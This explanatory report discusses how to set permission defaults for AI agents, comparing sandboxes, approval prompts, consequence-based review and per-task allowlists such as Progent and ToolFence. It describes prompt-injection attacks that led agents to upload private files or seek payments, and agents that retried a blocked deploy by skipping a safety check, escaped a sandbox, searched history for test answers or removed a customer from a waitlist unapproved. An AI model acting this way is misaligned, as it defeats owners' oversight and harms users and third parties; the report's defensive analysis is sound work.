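A sandbox can remove the need for many permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox where the agent can work freely with files in the project folder and connect to approved servers. The user gets a request only when the agent tries to reach something outside these limits. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

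A sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. If an agent can read every file on a computer and connect to any server, an attacker may be able to make it send out private keys. Restricting only network access may not be enough, because an agent that can change system files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Fewer prompts should help people pay attention but may not make approval reliable. If the experiment is a good guide, cutting a session from 100 prompts to 16 would keep the user in the early part of the session, where testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. People might do better when every prompt concerns something outside the sandbox, but the experiment didn't test this.

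Approval can also remove the sandbox's protection. Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that can run a command without the sandbox's limits, so one careless click may be enough to run a dangerous command unrestricted. In Cowork's original design, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no outside process could grant it an exception. This design avoided careless approvals, but an agent that needed something outside the machine couldn't get it.

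Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This way of supervising requires fewer decisions, but users have to notice a mistake before it does damage, which is difficult when several agents are working at once or the agent runs overnight.

Another option is to ask about a whole plan before the agent starts. In the shop example, the owner could see that the plan deletes the old addresses and ask the agent to keep them for a month. The owner could also check that the agent has permission to bring the shop back online. The runtime would still have to check each action, because the agent might depart from the plan or find something the plan doesn't cover.

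### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft places human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft code to train its models, so it is too early to know how well trained models will follow it. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the company opened the draft to public consultation and planned to publish a revision towards the end of 2026, to guide model development from 2027.

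Such a norm could cover some of the gaps in an enforced list. Suppose a runtime refuses an action, the agent looks for other ways to achieve the same effect, and each alternative has an independent 10% chance of being missing from the denylist. With 20 more attempts, the agent has an 88% chance of finding a gap. If the runtime stops it after three refusals in a row, it can make only two more attempts, and its chance falls to 19%. If the agent obeys the norm by giving up after the first refusal, its chance is zero.

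In Lim and Neo's tests, a written rule against editing read-only files completely stopped two of the three models from editing them, which gives some reason to think that a norm can help. Microsoft's results may differ because that rule was part of the project's instructions, whereas Microsoft plans to train its models on the code.

The norm also requires the model to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. If a runtime rule bars an agent from deleting an old build folder, deleting it with a different command is a workaround, but building the program in a new folder is a legitimate alternative because the old files remain. A useful test is whether the new action would cause the effect the rule was meant to prevent.

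Anthropic gives two examples of an agent trying another route after its first attempt failed. In one, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check, which was clearly a workaround. In the other, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No rule had forbidden the original upload, so a model might not see the second attempt as a workaround. Auto mode blocked the attempt because it would have made the report public.

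A norm against working around the rules is therefore less useful when the runtime allows unlisted actions by default, because the model gets no refusal to work around when it takes one. If the default is to ask or deny, the runtime waits for approval or refuses the action, and under the norm, the model should not look for another way to do it.

Enforcement is still needed because a model may ignore the norm, misunderstand it, or follow an attacker's instructions. The norm also needs to specify what a model should do when it is refused partway through a task. If a model takes the shop offline, is refused the next step and stops immediately, it hasn't worked around any rule, but customers still can't buy anything.

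## Which default suits an open-ended software environment?

The right default depends on how likely an unlisted action is to do harm, how bad the harm would be, and how much useful work a refusal would prevent. A coding agent can usually run unlisted commands inside a sandbox without much risk, but a payments agent should not send money to a recipient nobody has approved.

People who design and study agents disagree about how to handle unlisted actions. Some would deny them all, and others would allow them inside a sandbox. Some would decide based on how serious and reversible each action's effects are, and others would write a new allowlist for each task.

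### Differences between software and roads

Driving taxonomies change slowly. PAS 1883 came out in 2020, ISO 34503 in 2023 and the revised PAS 1883 in 2025, so anyone checking a domain definition against each new standard does so every two or three years. An agent's tools, however, can change on any day. A user can inspect a locally installed tool and keep the same version, but as Anthropic points out, the owner of a remote tool can change its behaviour after the user has approved it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, recommends keeping a copy of each tool's definition and checking for changes.

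Fast change in a software environment makes both permissive and restrictive defaults worse, so it is not a reason to choose either, but the default then determines more of what an agent may do.

The risk of attack favours denying by default. An attacker who learns that an agent may visit any site not on its denylist can register a new site the same day. Capable agents are a reason for the same default, even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It has found that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. These are anecdotes from one company and don't show how often such behaviour occurs.

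The ability to undo an action is a reason to permit more. A programmer can restore a deleted file from version control, or give the agent a copy of the project to work on, whereas nobody can undo a collision. However, a refusal also usually does less harm in software than in driving, which is a reason to deny more often.

Some software actions can't be undone. ASD (2026) describes an incident, first reported by ABC News, in which an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not reverse the change. Joining a waiting list looks harmless and reversible, and the assistant did this damage without an attacker's help.

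### A simple cost model

The formula for default denial in computer security also works here, with the chance of harm as the starting point. Let *p* be the chance that an unlisted action is harmful, *H* the cost of the harm, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless action. Allowing the action costs *pH* on average and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*R*, so allowing is cheaper only when

*p* < *R*/(*R* + *H*).

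The model is only an illustration, and the costs in this table are invented. Each row sets *R* to 1:

| Cost of the harm, *H* | Allowing is cheaper if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The lower thresholds are hard to check. An owner would need to observe about 30,000 unlisted actions, none of them harmful, to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% are harmful. Even then, the owner would know little about what happens once somebody attacks the agent.

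A third option is to ask a person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) compares the expected value of acting, doing nothing and asking, using LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings. In this approach, a program acts if the user very probably wants it to, does nothing if the user very probably doesn't, and asks if it is less certain.

Suppose that asking costs *c* for the interruption, and that the reviewer approves every harmless action but catches only a share *d* of the harmful ones. Asking then costs *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. It is cheaper than allowing when *p* > *c*/(*dH*), and cheaper than refusing when *p* < (*R* − *c*)/(*R* + (1 − *d*)*H*). With *R* = 1, *H* = 100 and *c* = 0.05, the best choice is:

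| Harmful actions the reviewer catches | Allow if *p* is below | Ask if *p* is between | Refuse if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05% | 0.05% and 95% | 95% |
| 89% | 0.06% | 0.06% and 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 17% | 0.29% | 0.29% and 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.99% | Never | 0.99% |

The lower three catch rates are those of the classifier, fresh testers and tired testers in Anthropic's experiment with a planted command. Asking is the best choice for almost any *p* if the reviewer is perfect. With the losses used here, it is never the best choice if the reviewer is tired, because a tired reviewer misses too much to justify even a small interruption.

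An attacker changes *p* itself. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% succeeded when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt each one. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since at least one of 100 independent attempts with a 0.1% chance each would succeed about 9.5% of the time.

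Suppose an agent takes one unlisted action per session, and the action is harmful only if an attack has succeeded. With *R* = 1 and *H* = 100, the expected loss after a single attempt is 0.1 from allowing the action and about 1 from refusing it, so the owner should allow it. After 100 attempts, *p* is 5% and the expected loss is 5 from allowing and 0.95 from refusing, so deny is now the better default, even though the agent, its tools and its list are the same.

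The four positions deal with different parts of the formula. Denying by default everywhere avoids the need to estimate *p*, and a sandbox lowers *H*. Sorting actions by consequence allows a different default for each level of *H*. An allowlist written for the task takes most of the harmless actions out of the unlisted group, which raises *p* for those that remain.

### Deny by default everywhere

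Sharma and Grossman designed AC4A so that an agent needs explicit permission to use any resource except unlisted elements of web pages. They compare it to Unix file permissions and consider access control a prerequisite for other defences.

The best argument for denying by default is that it works even when the model misunderstands the user. An agent asked to find a good flight might buy one. If it has permission to search but not to pay, no vague request, mistake by the model or hostile web page can lead to a purchase, and the user doesn't have to estimate how likely each of these is.

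Zhang and colleagues extend the principle to information. In their proposed framework, a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and starts a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent receives only the details its task needs and disappears when the task ends. If releasing a detail looks risky, the system withholds it and may ask the user to justify the release. In one of their examples, a user wants help with a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool sends the agent an instruction to authorise a $500 payment. A temporary agent that never received the card number could not reveal it to that tool.

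Denial limits which actions an agent can take, but doesn't make the permitted ones correct. Permitted access can also reveal denied information. Sharma and Grossman imagine an agent that may read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an event this week is marked "weekly", the agent can work out part of next week's calendar.

The main objection is how much has to be listed. AC4A relies on each application to define which permissions an action needs, and on users to grant the right ones. This is manageable for a calendar, which has few kinds of actions and resources, but a programmer's shell has far more. Zhang and colleagues propose that software write and adjust the policies, which is similar to proposals to generate an allowlist for each task.

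### Allow by default inside a sandbox

Anthropic favours containment for much of its own work, arguing that owners should limit what an agent can do rather than supervise each action. If a password never enters the sandbox, no careless user, resourceful model or attacker can extract it from there. The owner also doesn't need to list the thousands of commands that are harmless inside the sandbox.

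Claude Code's sandbox sets a restrictive boundary. It lets the agent write in the project folder but denies network access by default. OpenAI gives Codex similar limits. Anthropic applies its limits to every program that a command starts, including scripts, so the agent can't avoid them by writing one.

A sandbox lowers *H* to the value of what is inside it. Suppose the worst an agent can do is spoil a project copy that takes an hour to restore, while refusing a harmless action delays the programmer by ten minutes. Allowing unlisted actions then wastes less time on average than refusing them, unless more than one in seven is harmful. The owner can reduce the damage further by choosing how to share each folder. Claude Cowork can open a folder as read-only, readable and writable, or writable without permission to delete.

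The argument depends on the boundary holding, and Anthropic describes several failures. In one, an attacker put a file in a folder that a Cowork user had shared. The file contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own address, which Cowork needs to function.

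Anthropic concluded that permission to contact a site is permission to use every function the site offers. It added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials, so that data can't be sent to another account. This worked because Anthropic controls both the sandbox and the service. An owner who allows a code host or a file-sharing site usually can't tell from outside the service which account will receive the data.

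Other failures happened before the boundary was in place. Three vulnerabilities reported to Anthropic let code run before a Claude Code user had agreed to trust anything. In the simplest case, a programmer opened a downloaded project, and Claude Code ran a command from the project's settings before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these vulnerabilities by making Claude Code read project settings only after the user agrees.

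Containment can also hide what an agent does. The isolation that confined Claude to Cowork's virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from seeing inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. Permissive rules inside a sandbox therefore make it harder to notice an unexpected action in time to stop it.

### Set the default by consequence and reversibility

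Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend that an agent pause for human approval before any critical or irreversible action, such as a financial transaction, a change to a production database or an important email. Digital Watch reports in *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* that *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD and international partners, also keeps human approval for high-impact actions. Jin and colleagues list confirmation among the safeguards against irreversible side effects.

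This position uses people's limited attention well. At a given *p*, an action with *H* = 10,000 needs 1,000 times as much caution as one with *H* = 10, so it makes little sense to ask about both. If an agent asks only about the few actions that could do lasting damage, its user has more time to read each request and may stay alert longer.

OpenAI (2026) follows the same principle when its own staff use Codex. Everyday low-risk actions should proceed without interruption, while higher-risk ones stop for review. When Codex requests permission to leave its sandbox, a reviewing model receives the planned action and the recent context. The reviewing model can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

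A category such as "irreversible" covers actions that nobody has listed, but the agent or its reviewer must judge from an action's consequences whether it belongs there. The gym's waiting list shows how easily that judgment can go wrong. The same command can also have different consequences in different places. For example, deleting a file is reversible only if version control has a copy.

The risk of read-only commands is especially easy to misjudge because they change nothing. One of OpenAI's sample rules lets Codex run `kubectl get` without approval and outside the sandbox, so that engineers can inspect the software running on a group of servers. Codex matches rules against the beginning of a command, so unless a stricter rule applies, this one also covers `kubectl get secret`, which can display stored passwords if the engineer's account has access to them. Once a password has been displayed,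 its disclosure to the agent and to anyone who reads the transcript can't be undone.

When an action's consequences are unclear, the cautious default is to treat it as irreversible. But then the agent will ask about many harmless actions, and its user may stop reading the requests carefully.

### Write an allowlist for each task

An agent that pays bills in the morning and summarises email in the afternoon needs different tools for each task. A permanent allowlist has to include both sets, so the agent can make payments while it reads strangers' messages. An allowlist written only for summarising email can leave out the payment tool.

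Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests that aren't on its permanent list, and five are harmful, so *p* is 0.5%. With *R* = 1, refusing them all causes less total loss than allowing them all only if *H* is above 199. If a list written for each task correctly covers 950 of the 995 harmless requests, 50 remain unlisted. Five of those are harmful, so *p* rises to 10%, and refusing all 50 causes less total loss whenever *H* is above 9.

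Del Rosario and colleagues would narrow the list further, to the tools needed for each step. Their agent writes a complete plan before it reads any outside material, and a separate component carries it out. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, that component can use only the calculator during the calculation. A hostile web page can't add an action to the plan, though it may still corrupt the text that goes into the email. But the agent can't know in advance everything it will need.

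#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the list change during the task. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions, such as allowing posts to Slack, a workplace chat service, only if the recipient is alice. An ordinary program then checks every tool call, applying the forbidding rules first and blocking any call that no rule covers.

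After each call, a model checks whether the policy might need to change. It receives the request and the call but not the result, so hostile text in the result can't influence this decision. If so, a model that does receive the result proposes a new policy. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically if it allows no call that the old one blocked. Otherwise it needs approval.

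In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that email only | First policy |
| The list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Add reading emails, finding the user's Slack name and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
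| The user's Slack name, alice | Post only to alice | Automatic |
| An email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker | If the model is fooled, add sending email | Needs approval |

The solver can't distinguish the useful expansion from the attack, because both add permissions in response to an email. It guarantees only that neither happens without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and ASB. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded. With it, only 1.0% and 3.9% did, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the researchers always let the agent use harmless read-only tools. They left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, since Progent isn't meant to stop attacks that need only permitted actions.

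In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore blocked nothing, and the low attack rates reflect how well the model wrote the policies. A policy that never changed from its first version reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from reading the request before the agent saw any hostile text.

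Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, which suggests that a person would have few to approve. No attack succeeded with manual approval. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would refuse unrestricted use of a payment tool and reject an attacker's address. Few users review permission prompts that carefully.

#### ToolFence

In ToolFence, a model converts the user's request into permissions that apply only to that task. Li and colleagues give this model only the request and trusted tool descriptions. Each permission specifies where important arguments must come from and how many times the permission can be used, as in the $100 bill example.

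A program that contains no language model checks each call. Li and colleagues describe it as a Petri net, a mathematical model in which an action can happen only when the tokens it requires are present. An approved permission creates a token. Material the agent reads goes into a separate store, where it can supply a value, such as an account number, but can never create a token.

The program reserves a token before the agent acts. A successful action uses up the token, and a confirmed failure returns it. If the outcome is unknown, the token stays reserved, so an agent that loses its connection halfway through a payment can't simply pay again.

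After the reviewing model grants a missing permission, the agent must propose the action again, and the program checks it against the new permission. In later tasks, ToolFence can reuse the general form of an approved permission, such as "a payment whose recipient and amount come from the request", but it doesn't keep the recipient or the amount.

With Qwen3-max, ToolFence had these results:

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed without and with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed without and with ToolFence |
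|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ASB | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

ToolFence reduced ordinary task completion by 1.3 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 17 to 21 points for the simple tool filter in the same tests. It increased the average time on 200 AgentDojo cases from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds. The results don't show whether ToolFence is better than Progent, because the two teams used different models and attacks. Without any defence, the AgentDojo attacks succeeded almost twice as often in Progent's tests as in ToolFence's.

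#### Mistakes by the model that writes the policy

The two systems enforce their policies reliably, but a model writes those policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could cause the update mechanism to relax them. Progent's solver partly addresses this objection because it detects every expansion of a policy. But it compares the new policy with the old one, not with what the user wanted. If the first policy allows payments to anyone, a later policy that does the same isn't an expansion, so nobody has to approve it.

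Shi and colleagues also tried to fool the policy-writing model directly. In one attack, the hostile text included an instruction to update the policy and allow all tools. In another, an automated system searched for effective wording. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even with every expansion still approved automatically. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify these tools without already knowing which ones to trust.

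The AgentLAB results are more concerning. Its attacks spread their instructions over several records, so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. Li and colleagues found that ToolFence's reviewing model may then grant overly broad permissions. With Llama 3.3 70B, 38.3% of these attacks still succeeded. An agent most needs a flexible allowlist during long tasks with many legitimate changes of plan, but these tasks also give an attacker the most chances to influence the agent.

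### A coding agent, a browsing agent and a payments agent

The same agent may need several defaults. The costs below are again invented, with *R* = 1 in every row:

| Agent | Unlisted action | *H* | Allowing is cheaper if *p* is below | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Run a new command in a sandbox | 2 | 33% | Allow |
| Coding | Connect to a new site with private code in reach | 1,000 | 0.1% | Deny, or ask |
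| Browsing | Read a new page without any private data | 5 | 17% | Allow |
| Browsing | Change a booking or an account | 200 | 0.5% | Ask |
| Payments | Pay a new recipient | 10,000 | 0.01% | Deny until a person approves |

**Coding.** A coding agent suits a sandbox better than the other two. It constantly needs new commands, so refusals would be frequent, and most of its mistakes affect only files that the programmer can restore. OWASP recommends a sandbox with temporary credentials and no network access unless the current task needs it. It also recommends removing email, payment and administrative tools, which a coding agent rarely needs.

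OWASP also recommends an allowlist of commands. Inside a good sandbox, an allowlist adds less protection than it would on an ordinary computer, and it causes more refusals. It makes more sense if the agent has to run where it can reach passwords or cloud accounts that the owner can't move elsewhere.

The sandbox confines the agent's commands, but the code the agent writes eventually leaves the sandbox. A project may contain scripts that run automatically when somebody installs or tests it, often with access to a company's passwords. An agent could put a harmful command in such a script without leaving the sandbox, and the command would run later on another computer. OWASP therefore tells programmers to review changes to these files especially carefully. A sensible policy is to allow unlisted edits inside the sandbox but require a person to approve any change to these scripts before the code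 leaves.

A sandbox helps less with a browsing agent, because the agent's important effects happen on other people's computers. For example, running the gym assistant in a virtual machine could not have stopped it from removing the other customer.

Allowlists for each task are also harder to write. A payment tool has named arguments, such as a recipient and an amount, but a browsing agent may just click at a point on the screen. Progent doesn't cover agents that work this way, though Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version might restrict clicks to certain regions of the screen. AC4A can control access to parts of web pages, and Sharma and Grossman demonstrate it on a task that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. But someone has to describe each page's elements first, and nobody will have done that for a site the agent has just discovered.

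The most practical default depends on what the agent is doing and what data it can access. An agent without logins or private files can read unfamiliar pages with little risk because it has nothing to leak. Once it has private data, even opening a web address can send some of that data to an attacker. The owner could use one browser session for exploring and another, limited to a short allowlist of sites, for anything that requires a login. In the second session, the agent should ask before submitting a form and say who else the submission would affect.

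The case for denying actions by default is strongest for a payments agent. It needs few kinds of action, attackers have an obvious reason to target it, and a transfer may be impossible to recover. Refusing a payment usually only delays it. ASD (2026) advises organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and introduce them gradually, which is a reason not to begin with payments.

An owner who does want such an agent can combine a permanent denial with a separate permission for each bill, as ToolFence does. Each permission would fix the recipient, the amount and the number of payments. A spending limit outside the model's control would reduce *H* if a permission was wrong. With a limit of $200 a day, an attacker who got past every other check could take only $200 that day, rather than everything in the account.

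These controls don't help if the user has been deceived, as in the ToolFence test where the request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's. A person should confirm each new recipient through a channel that the agent can't read or change, for example by calling the landlord on a number from the signed lease. This check takes a few minutes and isn't needed for regular recipients. If the rent is due that day, the owner needs to be reachable, because the agent should not make the payment alone.
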